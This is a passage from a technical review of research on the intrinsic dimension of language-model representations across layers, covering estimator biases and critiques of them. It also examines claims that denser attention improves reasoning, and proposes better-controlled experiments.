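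Levina and Bickel knew of this bias but expected it to matter little in practice, because they thought most interesting data would have a low dimension. Schulte and Rügamer show that the bias grows drastically with the true dimension for both maximum likelihood and TwoNN, and the vectors of current models have thousands of entries. Researchers therefore often treat estimates as lower bounds. This is only a rule of thumb, since noise can push an estimate up, as it did for the spiral. If the bias differs between two layers, the layer with the higher estimate may not have the higher dimension.

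## Estimated dimension from layer to layer, and whether it is a dimension

The estimated intrinsic dimension of a trained network's representations usually rises in the early layers, peaks, and falls towards the output. Ansuini and colleagues reported this pattern in 2019 for image classifiers, using TwoNN and 500 photographs from each of seven categories. They also found that classifiers with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer did better on new images. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues extended the work to transformers for images and proteins, and briefly examined one language model. They found an early peak, then a valley and, less consistently, a second peak. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) reported the same expansion and contraction in protein models.

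### A high-dimensional phase in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, tested language models more thoroughly. They took 50,000 excerpts of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the last token's stream vector at every layer of OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five models have 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, but the Gride estimates were only of the order of ten. In four models, the high-dimensional phase started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the output.

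Two controls link the peak to what the models have learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting the excerpts, the estimate stayed low at every layer. Shuffling doesn't change how often each token occurs, so the choice of last tokens can't explain the difference. In Pythia's published training checkpoints, the peak was absent at the start and grew as training went on.

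Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak is where the model first forms an abstract description of the text. Simple classifiers trained on a layer's vectors do poorly at syntactic and semantic tasks before the peak and fairly well from there on. Vectors from the peaks of different models also predict each other. To compare two layers, Cheng and colleagues use the information imbalance

$$\Delta(A\to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j:\ r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

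For each of the $N$ texts, one finds its nearest neighbour at layer $A$ and that neighbour's rank at layer $B$, then averages these ranks over all the texts. The result is near 0 if neighbours stay neighbours and near 1 if the ranks at $B$ are unrelated to those at $A$. It is high when $A$ is a peak layer and $B$ is the first layer, so texts that are close at the peak were not close at the start.

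All of this is correlation across layers, and many things change between layers 6 and 20. Cheng and colleagues also report that models whose peak begins earlier predict text better, but with five models that rests on very few cases. (The attention sinks that compress the middle layers don't contradict a peak there. They compress the tokens of one text, whereas these clouds contain one token from each of many texts.)

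Brain-scan studies have given similar but slightly inconsistent results. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the layers with high estimated dimension are also the ones whose vectors best predict brain responses to language. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used vectors of image captions to predict brain responses to images, and the best layers came after the high-dimensional phase.

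### Multiple-choice questions

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated dimension in 28 open-weight models while the models answered multiple-choice questions. At each layer they recorded the MLP's output for the last token and the residual stream after the layer had added that output. The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37. The MLP outputs showed a clear hump, but the estimates for the stream changed more smoothly and often in one direction. A curve for MLP outputs isn't comparable with the stream curves of Cheng and colleagues, because an MLP output is only the latest change to the stream.

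Joshi and colleagues applied the output layer to the stream vector at every depth and scored the resulting answers to find out when a model's answer becomes fixed. On MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge, accuracy always rose most sharply after the dimension peaked. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, accuracy rose as the dimension fell. The researchers infer that models compress information just before the answer becomes fixed, but they call the evidence correlational.

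The evidence that a peak in dimension marks the decision is weaker than the regular order of events suggests. When Pythia models did arithmetic, accuracy began to rise where the dimension of the residual stream reached a low point, not after a peak. If either a peak or a trough can mark the decision, almost any curve will have one near the right layer. Dimension may also fall towards the output simply because a vector that only has to select A, B, C or D can lose most of what distinguished one question from another.

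Joshi and colleagues found little support for measuring a model's quality by the last layer's dimension estimate, which Ansuini and colleagues had done for image classifiers. In the Llama family, lower estimates went with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between datasets. The correlation disappeared among all models that did better than the baseline.

### Peaks of about 20 in six models

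Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found peaks of nearly the same height in six smaller models. He used every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 vectors per layer:

| Model | Vector length | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood | Last layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
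| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

Mabrok concludes that the vectors lie on a smooth curved surface whose dimension hardly depends on the model. The TwoNN peaks span only 2.9 dimensions, but the two estimators differ by 4 to 8 dimensions for the same model, and the maximum-likelihood estimates peak higher for the larger model of each family. Both methods also underestimate high dimensions more than low ones, which pushes high values closer together. With 1,800 vectors, many from the same passages, this bias could easily shrink a true difference between models to the size of those in the TwoNN column.

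A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so it means little that the vectors fit on a low-dimensional surface. The estimates describe how densely the points sit around one another, and the surface is an interpretation of that density.

### Dimension during training

Changes within a single model are easier to interpret than values from different models. Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tracked average local dimension through several kinds of training. They typically took 60,000 token vectors from the last layer, found the 128 nearest neighbours of each, applied TwoNN inside each neighbourhood, and averaged the results.

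Fine-tuning lowered this average only for the kind of text in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on dialogues from the MultiWOZ collection lowered the estimates for unseen MultiWOZ dialogues by 1.19 standard deviations. The estimates shifted by 0.1 standard deviations for Wikipedia and 0.08 for Reddit comments.

The second experiment concerned grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 197, where for example $155 + 88 = 46$. They used between 10% and 50% of all possible sums, with five runs for each share. Every network soon got nearly all its training sums right. The dimension rose in all of them during the first few thousand steps, then dropped in those that went on to solve new sums. It stayed high in the networks trained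 on only 10% or 15% of the sums, which never generalised within 60,000 steps.

Ruppik and colleagues computed the dimension from the training sums alone, and it dropped at the same time as accuracy on new sums rose. The drop therefore detects generalisation without held-out examples, which training accuracy could not do. It gives little advance warning, although they describe it as a prediction of grokking.

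The other two experiments are harder to judge. In a model that tracks what a user wants during a dialogue, the prediction error on held-out data was lowest after 7,500 batches, but accuracy and dimension kept improving and levelled off after roughly 25,000. The dimension was therefore a better guide than the error to when to stop training. In a model that recognises emotions, the dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first pass through the data and then rose to about 8. Ruppik and colleagues interpret this rise as overfitting because the error on held-out data rose as well, although they treated the same kind of rise in error as misleading in the dialogue model. The emotion model's accuracy improved on rare emotions until about the third pass but got worse on common ones.

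*Less is More* warns that the absolute values of its dimension estimates depend on sample size and neighbourhood size, so only changes from a common starting point are meaningful.

### The Lipschitz argument

Schulte and Rügamer object to the whole practice. They accept the measured curves but argue that whatever rises in them can't be intrinsic dimension.

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor $K$:

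$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le K\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

Matrix multiplications, ReLU, SiLU, softmax and the usual normalisations all have this property, and so does any chain of functions that have it. Such a function can't raise the pointwise dimension. It sends a ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$ into a ball of radius $K\rho$ around $f(x)$, so the second ball has at least as much probability as the first. Write $p$ for the probabilities before the function and $q$ for those after it. For small $\rho$, where the logarithms in the denominators are negative,

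$$\frac{\log q_{f(x)}(K\rho)}{\log (K\rho)} \;\le\; \frac{\log p_x(\rho)}{\log \rho + \log K}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks, $\log K$ becomes negligible. The left side tends to the dimension after the function and the right side to the dimension before it. The true dimension can therefore only fall or stay the same from layer to layer, while the estimates rise. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are unreliable even for relative changes, because no consistent bias could turn a falling curve into a rising one.

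They add a second argument for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so one could list all possible texts, and each text gives one vector. If a text has probability $c$, every ball around its vector, however small, has probability at least $c$. The quotient $\log p_x(r)/\log r$ goes to zero as $r$ shrinks, because its numerator stays bounded while its denominator goes to minus infinity. By this definition, the dimension is exactly zero at every layer of every language model.

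The Lipschitz premise holds up fairly well. Ordinary self-attention is Lipschitz only on inputs of bounded size, as Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge, but normalisation keeps the inputs to Llama's attention blocks on an ellipsoid. Mixture-of-experts layers are not Lipschitz, because their output jumps when the router switches experts. The argument extends easily to them, though, because each layer is Lipschitz inside each of its finitely many cells, and a union of finitely many pieces has the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece.

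### A last-token vector draws on the whole text

A more serious problem is that, for language models, the theorem applies to a different cloud from the one researchers measure. A transformer layer maps the vectors of all tokens in a text to new vectors. For 20-token excerpts in Llama-3-8B, that is a function of $20\times4096 = 81{,}920$ numbers, and the theorem limits the dimension of clouds in that space. The published curves describe only the last token's 4,096 numbers. These numbers are not a function of the last token's previous vector alone, because attention adds information from the other 19 tokens.

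A small example with continuous vectors shows what can happen. Let every text have two tokens. The first token's vector $x_1$ can be anywhere in a square, and the second token's vector $x_2$ is always the same. The pair has dimension 2 and the last token has dimension 0. If an attention head now averages the two vectors equally and adds the result to the stream, the last token becomes

$$x_2' = x_2 + \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2).$$

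This fills a square half as wide as the first, so the last token's dimension has risen from 0 to 2. The pair as a whole still has dimension 2, in agreement with the theorem.

The arithmetic prompts that Joshi and colleagues gave to Pythia are a real case of this kind. They have the form "Q:What is 12 plus 30? A:", so they all end in the same token, and that token's vector starts out the same in every prompt. Any spread among these vectors at later layers comes from attention. Schulte and Rügamer mention that the last vector encodes the entire text, but they don't say what this implies for their theorem. In their image transformers, they also measured a single summary token. So in transformers, a rising dimension estimate for one token doesn't contradict the theorem.

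The contradiction is real for the convolutional image classifiers this research began with. In these networks the measured vector is the layer's complete output, yet the estimated dimension still rises, even when Schulte and Rügamer compute it for one category of photographs at a time.

### Dimension at a finite scale

But an estimate can rise without being wrong, because estimators measure how fast the number of points grows between two actual radii, not in the limit. If a ball of radius $r_1$ contains $n_1$ points and one of radius $r_2$ contains $n_2$, the dimension at that scale is

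$$\frac{\log (n_2/n_1)}{\log (r_2/r_1)}.$$

A Lipschitz function can raise this number. Scatter 100 points over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Neighbours are about 10 units apart, so the width is negligible and the points look like a line. Now shrink the long side to 1 unit. No distance has grown, so the function is Lipschitz with $K=1$, but the points now fill a square and an estimator correctly returns a value near 2. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) had already used a stretched direction of this kind to explain why estimates can rise in early layers. (In that paper's own networks, trained on artificial data, the estimate fell with every layer.)

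Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement for future estimators, that estimates never increase from layer to layer, but an estimator that met this requirement would have to describe the strip incorrectly.

The dimension of zero for finite vocabularies is also correct, and it has the same limitation. A sheet of paper consists of separate atoms, so its dimension is also zero in the limit, but it is still useful to know that the sheet is flat at the scale of a millimetre. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because one can imagine a continuous range of colours between two pixels, although a stored photograph is just as discrete as a text. Their argument does rule out speaking of "the" dimension of a model's vectors without specifying a scale. Cheng and colleagues handled this by varying the neighbourhood size and choosing, by eye, one at which the estimate was stable.

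### What the estimates follow

In the second half of their paper, Schulte and Rügamer look for the cause of the curves. They ran their 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and compared Gride estimates with simpler measurements. The number of components in each vector can't explain the curves, because it is 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine between prompts can't explain them either, because it hardly changes with depth in any of the three models.

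In the early layers, a point's distances to its near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1. Suppose a typical point has its first neighbour at distance 10 and its second at 11. The TwoNN estimate is then $1/\ln(11/10)$, or about 10. If both distances grow by 5, the estimate rises to $1/\ln(16/15)$, or about 15.

Schulte and Rügamer attribute the growing distances to the growing size of the stream vectors. That can only partly explain the rise in the estimate, because doubling the length of every vector would double both distances and leave the estimate at 10. The cloud must also change shape for the estimate to rise.

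They also found that the spectral entropy of the cloud rises and falls over much the same layers as the Gride estimate, and they suggest that the shape of the curves reflects how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. That would be a simpler explanation, and entropy is easier to compute and interpret. But two measures can rise and fall together without measuring the same thing. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, reports that Lee and colleagues (2025) found a difference in language models, where intrinsic dimension follows how a text's meaning is built up from its parts, while linear dimension follows more superficial properties.

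### Neighbours that end in the same word

The scale of a measurement also determines which texts count as neighbours. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, texts ending in a noun have a higher estimated dimension than texts ending in a preposition. The order reversed when both classes had 25 different words with 400 texts each, so the first result does not by itself show that nouns have richer meanings.

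The reversal comes from counting. Vectors of texts that end in the same word form a cluster. If $N$ texts end in $n$ different words, with $m = N/n$ texts per word, and the estimator looks as far as the $k$-th neighbour, there are two clear cases. For $k < m$ all the neighbours can lie in the text's own cluster, so the estimate describes how one word varies with context. Gride compares the $k$-th neighbour with the one halfway there, so for $k/2 \ge m$ both must come from other clusters, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. The changeover begins at

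$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ and $k = 128$, that is about 78 words. The two comparisons then look like this:

| Sample | Different last words | Texts per word, on average | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, natural mix | over 2,600 | about 4 | arrangement of words |
| Prepositions, natural mix | about 43 | about 230 | contexts of one word |
| Either class, matched | 25 | 400 | contexts of one word |

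The first comparison was therefore between two different quantities. Osman and colleagues varied the number of nouns from 1 to 10,000 and the neighbourhood size from 16 to 512, and the changeover occurred where the formula predicts. The same was true in seven other models and with the maximum-likelihood estimator. The formula has no adjustable constants, which makes this one of the most convincing results on the subject.

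The middle-layer peak appears both when the estimator stays within one word and when it compares many, so the mix of words doesn't produce it. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only in samples close to the changeover between these two cases, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. In those layers, clusters of the same word start to overlap, so an estimator with a fixed neighbourhood switches from comparing points within one word to comparing points across words partway through the model.

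The second peaks that Cheng et al. and Valeriani et al. saw could have the same origin, because ordinary text always mixes the two cases. If one word in twenty is "the", about 500 of 10,000 excerpts end in it, and the 64 neighbours of one of these excerpts can all end in "the" too. If an excerpt ends in a rare noun, too few others share its last word to make up all 64 neighbours.

Osman and colleagues' data also complicate the idea that the model abstracts away from the input at the peak. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a text's closest neighbours ended in the same word as the text, even in samples with thousands of different nouns, so texts were still grouped by their last word at the peak. These texts were several sentences long and ended in selected words, whereas Cheng and colleagues used random 20-token excerpts, which may account for some of the difference.

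### Short rows in the embedding table

The curve is lowest before the first layer, and the estimate there is also questionable. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) examined the tables from which models look up their token vectors. If the vectors lay on a smooth surface, the number of neighbours around each token would grow as a fixed power of the radius. A statistical test rejected this at some tokens, including "Georgia" and "Vladimir". The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens. In GPT-2 the median was 389, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 2 to 531.

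Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, explains most of that variation. Many tables contain a group of unusually short vectors near the origin. Suppose ordinary vectors have length 10 and point in nearly perpendicular directions. Two of them are then about $10\sqrt2 \approx 14.1$ apart, but each is only about 10 from every short vector. An ordinary vector's two nearest neighbours are therefore both short vectors, at almost equal distances. If those distances are 10.00 and 10.01, the TwoNN estimate is about 1,000, however the ordinary vectors are arranged.

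Quemy measured the tables with the maximum-likelihood estimator and five neighbours, then removed the shortest 10% of vectors or scaled all vectors to the same length:

| Model | Full table | Without the shortest 10% | Scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| K3 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
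| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |

Removing a random 10% instead raised the estimates slightly. Putting back a quarter of the short vectors was enough to restore nearly the full value for Pythia-160M. An earlier report that the dimension of Pythia's table grows with the size of the model, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion, also failed this test. Without the short vectors, it lies between about 10 and 17 at every size. (GLM-4.7 is an exception to scaling because it has 485 vectors that are almost zero and share a direction. Scaling moves them all to nearly the same point, where they can form a new hub.)

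Scaling token vectors to equal length is also closer to the input each block uses, since each block normalises its input. A short vector that points in an unusual direction is near the origin before normalisation but not after it.

Quemy then repeated Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 of GPT-2's tokens. Removing the short vectors lowered the median dimension at small radii from 507 to 41, but the number of tokens that failed the formal test only fell from 3 to 2. The huge dimensions were an artefact of the short vectors, but the few formal rejections remain unexplained. Neither result transfers directly to later layers, where the vectors depend on context.

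### Changing the basis without changing the model

It is possible to rotate the 4,096-dimensional space of the residual stream and adjust all the weight matrices to compensate. Every vector then has different coordinates, but the model gives the same output for every text. A measurement that is supposed to describe the model's computation therefore shouldn't change under such a rotation.

Karasan shows that parallel analysis, a popular way of counting dimensions, fails this requirement. The method shuffles each coordinate's values among the tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and then counts the principal directions that have more variance than in the shuffled data. If a cloud varies only along the first axis, with variance 1, shuffling leaves that variance unchanged, so no direction stands out and the count is 0. If the same cloud is rotated by 45 degrees, two correlated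 coordinates share the variance. Shuffling then breaks the correlation and leaves a variance of about 0.5 in each direction, so the original variance of 1 stands out and the count is 1.

In an experiment with five language models and 75 comparisons, such rotations changed the count for 79% of texts in the median comparison, typically by 2 out of nearly 40. Karasan used the count to decide whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence for an answer, and the rotations flipped 26% of those decisions. Repeating the random shuffles without a rotation flipped none of 1,200 decisions.

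TwoNN, Gride and the participation ratio pass this test, because rotations change neither distances nor variances along principal directions. But other changes to a model's weights can also leave its predictions unchanged. Pythia's blocks and output layer all read the stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries. Adding 1,000 to every entry of one token's row in the embedding table and subtracting 500 from every entry of another's would therefore change no predictions. Yet in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the two tokens' stream vectors would be about $1500\times64 = 96{,}000$ apart at every layer. Nearest-neighbour estimates for such models avoid this ambiguity only if one subtracts each vector's mean, or normalises the vectors, before measuring distances.

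### Comparisons that remain sound

The most reliable comparisons keep the texts, sample size and neighbourhood fixed and change one thing about the model or the input. The contrast between real and shuffled text qualifies because both samples end in the same tokens. Other examples are the growth of the peak during Pythia's training and the falls that Ruppik and colleagues saw within single training runs. These results can be valid even if the estimate isn't a true dimension, as long as it responds to the same property of the point cloud before and after the change. One can check this by repeating the measurement at several neighbourhood sizes.

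Comparing layers of one model is nearly as safe up to the middle of the network, where the peak appears at every scale and in both of Osman and colleagues' regimes, but it is less safe in the last layers. If the estimate rises from 12 at layer 5 to 20 at layer 12, one can say that the texts around a given text differ in more independent ways at that distance. The effective rank or spectral entropy of the same vectors can help show whether the rise reflects only a more even spread of variance, and either takes little extra computation.

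Comparing absolute dimension estimates across papers supports almost no conclusions. An estimate of 20 from TwoNN on every token of 1,800 texts and an estimate of 20 from Gride on the last tokens of 10,000 texts describe different point clouds at different scales. The same problem affects comparisons of word classes with vocabularies of different sizes, of MLP outputs with residual stream vectors, and of embedding tables that still contain their low-norm rows.

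## Does denser attention lead to better reasoning?

Language models often reason better when the prompt contains worked examples, when they write out intermediate steps, or when they are larger. Cosentino and Shekkizhar offer one geometric explanation for all three. Longer texts give each head more tokens to attend to, and larger models have more heads, so the attention count can rise in every case. They argue in four steps that a higher count improves reasoning:

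1. When a token attends to more tokens, the input to the MLP can vary in more dimensions.
2. The number of MLP regions that this input can reach grows steeply with its dimension.
3. With more regions, the MLP can fit a complicated function more closely.
4. A closer fit leads to better reasoning.

The first three steps form a claim about expressive power, the range of functions a model can represent. If the claim is right, changing the prompt can make a model more expressive without changing its weights.

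### From attended tokens to a closer fit

The claim about dimension rests on the Minkowski sum theorem, which limits where the attention output could lie, but an actual prompt gives the MLP only one vector per token. The theorem's bound also doesn't depend on the attention count. For Llama 3 8B, which has the same vector length and number of heads as Llama-2-7B, the bound stops restricting the output at token 129. The questions in the main experiment below have roughly 30 to 60 words, so a few examples before a question are enough to pass that point, and adding more can raise the attention count but not the bound.

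The number of regions in the second step is a maximum, and it is already astronomically large for the second token of a text. Hanin and Rolnick's limit on the average number of regions in random networks also rises with the input dimension, which is some evidence that the actual number grows too. But a prompt can't add regions to a trained model, because training has fixed all the boundaries. Each token's vector falls in exactly one region. A different prompt moves the vector, perhaps into another region, and changes the set of places where it could have landed under other attention weights.

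The third step has a similar problem, because fitting happens during training. A network with more regions can match its training data more closely if training finds suitable weights, but the model doesn't fit anything when it reads a prompt. A close fit to the training data also doesn't guarantee correct answers to new questions, since a network with enough regions can memorise random labels. Cosentino and Shekkizhar acknowledge that approximation and generalisation differ, and leave the connection between them open. They add that the MLP makes a small error on every token, and that finer regions would keep these errors from building up as later steps combine the tokens. That is plausible for a function the model has learned to approximate, but it again concerns how well training went.

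### Fitting a sine wave

To test the claim about expressive power, Cosentino and Shekkizhar trained a model with one attention block and one MLP to reproduce a sine wave at 1,000 points in time. They varied the number of heads and the context length, for example from 1 head to 10 and from 10 tokens to 100. With more heads or a longer context, the MLP divided the time axis into more regions and the model fit the sine wave better.

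The experiment doesn't test the proposed mechanism, however, because the intrinsic dimension of the MLP's input is never more than 1. The only thing that varies is the time $t$, so the inputs form a curve whatever the context length. A curve can pass through more regions simply by winding more. Take the curve with coordinates $\cos t, \sin t, \dots, \cos nt, \sin nt$. Along it, the signal of a hidden unit is

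$$b + \sum_{f=1}^{n} (\alpha_f \cos ft + \beta_f \sin ft),$$

which crosses zero at most $2n$ times in one period. Fifty units therefore cut the curve into at most 300 pieces for $n=3$ and 600 for $n=6$. The number of pieces doubles when the linear dimension doubles, while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. This growth is proportional, not exponential.

The better fit also has simpler explanations. The model received each point in time as a set of sinusoids that depended on the context length, so a longer context gave it more sinusoids to combine into the target wave. More heads also meant more parameters. A fairer test would hold the number of parameters constant and use a target that doesn't resemble the inputs.

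### Worked examples in Llama 3

The main experiment used GSM8K-Zero, a dataset from Chiang and Lee's *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (2024). They took school mathematics problems, removed the original question, and asked instead for a number that the text already states. In one problem, a sea monster eats a ship every hundred years and "has consumed 847 people" over three hundred years, and the new question is how many people it has consumed in that time. The dataset has 2,978 such problems. Chiang and Lee manually checked 250 and estimate that about 85% of the dataset is valid.

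Cosentino and Shekkizhar selected about 300 problems that Llama 3 models had answered wrongly without examples. They then put 1 to 10 solved examples before each problem and recorded how the attention count changed in every layer. Mixtral 8x22B, another language model, judged the answers. In both the 8B and the 70B model, the share of correct answers was higher when the last layer's count rose more.

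The first layer's count was uninformative. It rose whatever they put in front of the question, because attention there is spread almost evenly over the tokens. (Their formula counts weights above a fixed 0.1, which can't be the rule behind this result. Even attention over more than ten tokens would then give a count of zero. The earlier rule, a tenth of the head's largest weight, does produce the rise.)

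In the control runs, the 8B model received random tokens or examples with shuffled text. The last layer's count rose only a little, and with random tokens it sometimes fell. About 40% of the answers were correct.

Even meaningless text turned roughly 40% of the failures into correct answers, so the real examples should be judged against that baseline. The model had failed on every one of these problems, so changing the prompt could only raise its score. The experiment left out problems the model originally got right, so it didn't measure how often added text does harm.

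The test is also a doubtful measure of reasoning. Chiang and Lee describe the task as closer to extracting an answer from a text than to mathematics, and models often fail it because they do unnecessary calculations. The chat version of Llama-2-7B included calculations in 88.6% of its answers. It was right in 36% of those and in 80% of the rest. When Chiang and Lee told it that it could skip the steps on simple questions, its overall accuracy rose from 41% to 68%.

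Solved examples may have the same effect. The reference answers in GSM8K-Zero are plain numbers, so examples taken from it probably show the model that a direct answer is enough. The improvement would then come from less reasoning. Llama 3 may fail for different reasons than Llama 2, but the experiment doesn't rule this explanation out. Invalid problems also add noise, and they are probably more common among the failures than in the whole dataset.

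### Length, relevance and attention sinks

The results pool prompts with 1 to 10 examples. More examples give the last token more text to attend to and may also make the task clearer, so the count and the accuracy could rise together without either affecting the other. Comparing only prompts with the same number of examples, say five, would remove most of this confound.

The relevance of the examples is a harder confounder to remove. If a model identifies the examples as useful, it may both attend to more of them and copy their format. The attention count would then be an effect of understanding the task. Attention sinks add noise because the count is very sensitive to the attention weight on the first token.

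*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested the effects of text length and content separately in a retrieval task, which is close to what GSM8K-Zero requires. Each text contained one statement to find, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The rest was either neutral text or similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the river. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96% or more with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but fell to between 11% and 21% with similar statements at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

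Across 126,473 trials on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, Liu found that the attention weight left on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the drop in the correct answer's probability, depending on the model. The logarithm of the text length explained 2% to 8%.

These results suggest that denser attention can be harmful. Suppose each statement is one token, and a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the right statement and spreads the other 0.4 thinly. If three other statements with the same score are added, each of the four gets a weight of about 0.21. The attention count rises from 1 to 4, while the weight on the right statement falls by almost two thirds. This is an inference from the softmax formula, not a measured result, because Liu did not compute the attention count or change the attention weights directly.

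Two other studies linked better reasoning to more concentrated attention. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gave models puzzles that require tracking an exact state through many steps, such as a sequence of swaps. Attention entropy correlated with accuracy at −0.68 to −0.74 in five open-weight models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was −0.74 in the last quarter of the layers and −0.42 in the early layers. *S^3* (2026) compared four variants of a reasoning model and found that the one with the most concentrated attention in layers 32 to 35 reasoned more efficiently at comparable performance.

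High entropy and a high attention count both indicate that a head spreads its attention, so these correlations have the opposite sign to the one Cosentino and Shekkizhar found. But Guo and colleagues warn that longer puzzles both raise entropy and lower accuracy, which could produce much of the correlation. The added text also differs between the experiments. Cosentino and Shekkizhar add helpful examples, while in Guo and colleagues' experiment the added text is the model's own steps, which may be mistaken. Both signs make sense if accuracy depends on whether the attended tokens are useful.

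### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would give every prompt the same length and fill the same positions with one of four kinds of material: solved examples of the task, solved examples of an unrelated task, neutral text, or statements that give a competing value for the requested number. It would also leave the first token out of the attention count. If density itself helps, accuracy should rise with the count across all four kinds of material. If relevance matters instead, accuracy should rise with the attention weight on the useful tokens, and the statements with competing values should raise the count while lowering accuracy.

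The extra text has to stay visible to the model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) hid up to 30,000 added tokens from attention, and performance still dropped by at least 7.9%. Liu found a similar loss on general-knowledge questions. In the retrieval task, though, hiding 32,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same tokens visible didn't lower it at all. Hidden tokens leave a long gap in the position numbers that doesn't occur in training, so masking itself harms performance.

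Even a controlled comparison of prompts would show only a correlation. To test causation, one could keep the prompt fixed and multiply the attention scores in the last layers by a factor slightly below 1. This flattens the weights and raises the count without adding information. If denser attention improves reasoning, the answers should improve. A factor slightly above 1 would serve as a control, because it disturbs the model in the opposite direction.

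### Studies that link good reasoning to low dimension

Three papers from 2026 seem to point the other way, towards low dimension. They are Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*; Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*; and Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*. Each uses "dimension" for a different quantity, and none of them uses it for the attention count:

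| Study | What it calls dimension | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosentino and Shekkizhar | Attention count | Llama 3 8B and 70B | A larger rise in the last layer goes with correct answers |
| Prasad and colleagues | Trained parameters needed to reach a set accuracy | Gemma-3 1B and 4B | Better reasoning styles need fewer |
| Ma and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour dimension of the vectors within one answer | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Low in all models, but a poor predictor of performance by itself |
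| Anderson | Principal directions that hold 95% of the variance across questions | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Lower in the larger model for law, unchanged for mathematics |

**Reasoning styles.** Prasad and colleagues measured a weight-space dimension. They wrote the solutions to the same mathematics problems in 14 styles and fine-tuned a model on each. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, so they could vary the number of trained parameters. The dimension of a style is the smallest number that reaches a fixed training accuracy, which was 63% for the 4B model. The last column gives average accuracy over six test sets:

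| Style of the solutions | Parameters needed, in millions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python program, executed | 1.5 | 46% |
| Free reasoning by a larger Gemma model | 2.1 | 42% |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.9 | 33% |
| The same, with 8 irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 12% |
| Filler text and the answer | 2,730 | 8% |
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7% |

The rank correlation between low dimension and high accuracy was 0.93 for the 4B model and 0.75 for the 1B model. Solution length predicted accuracy much less well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24. The filler text is a useful control because it lengthens the output without adding reasoning, and it hardly improved accuracy. The pattern also held on a set of visual and number puzzles where reasoning didn't help. Plain answers to these puzzles had both the lowest dimension and the highest accuracy of the four styles tested.

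The correlation makes the measure look more independent of accuracy than it is, because a style that the model learns well will reach 63% on the training problems with few parameters and will tend to do well on test problems too. The measure separates good styles from bad ones but is poor at ranking the good ones. Among the six styles that need fewer than 3 million parameters, accuracy ranges from 38% to 46%, and its rank correlation with dimension is only about 0.2.

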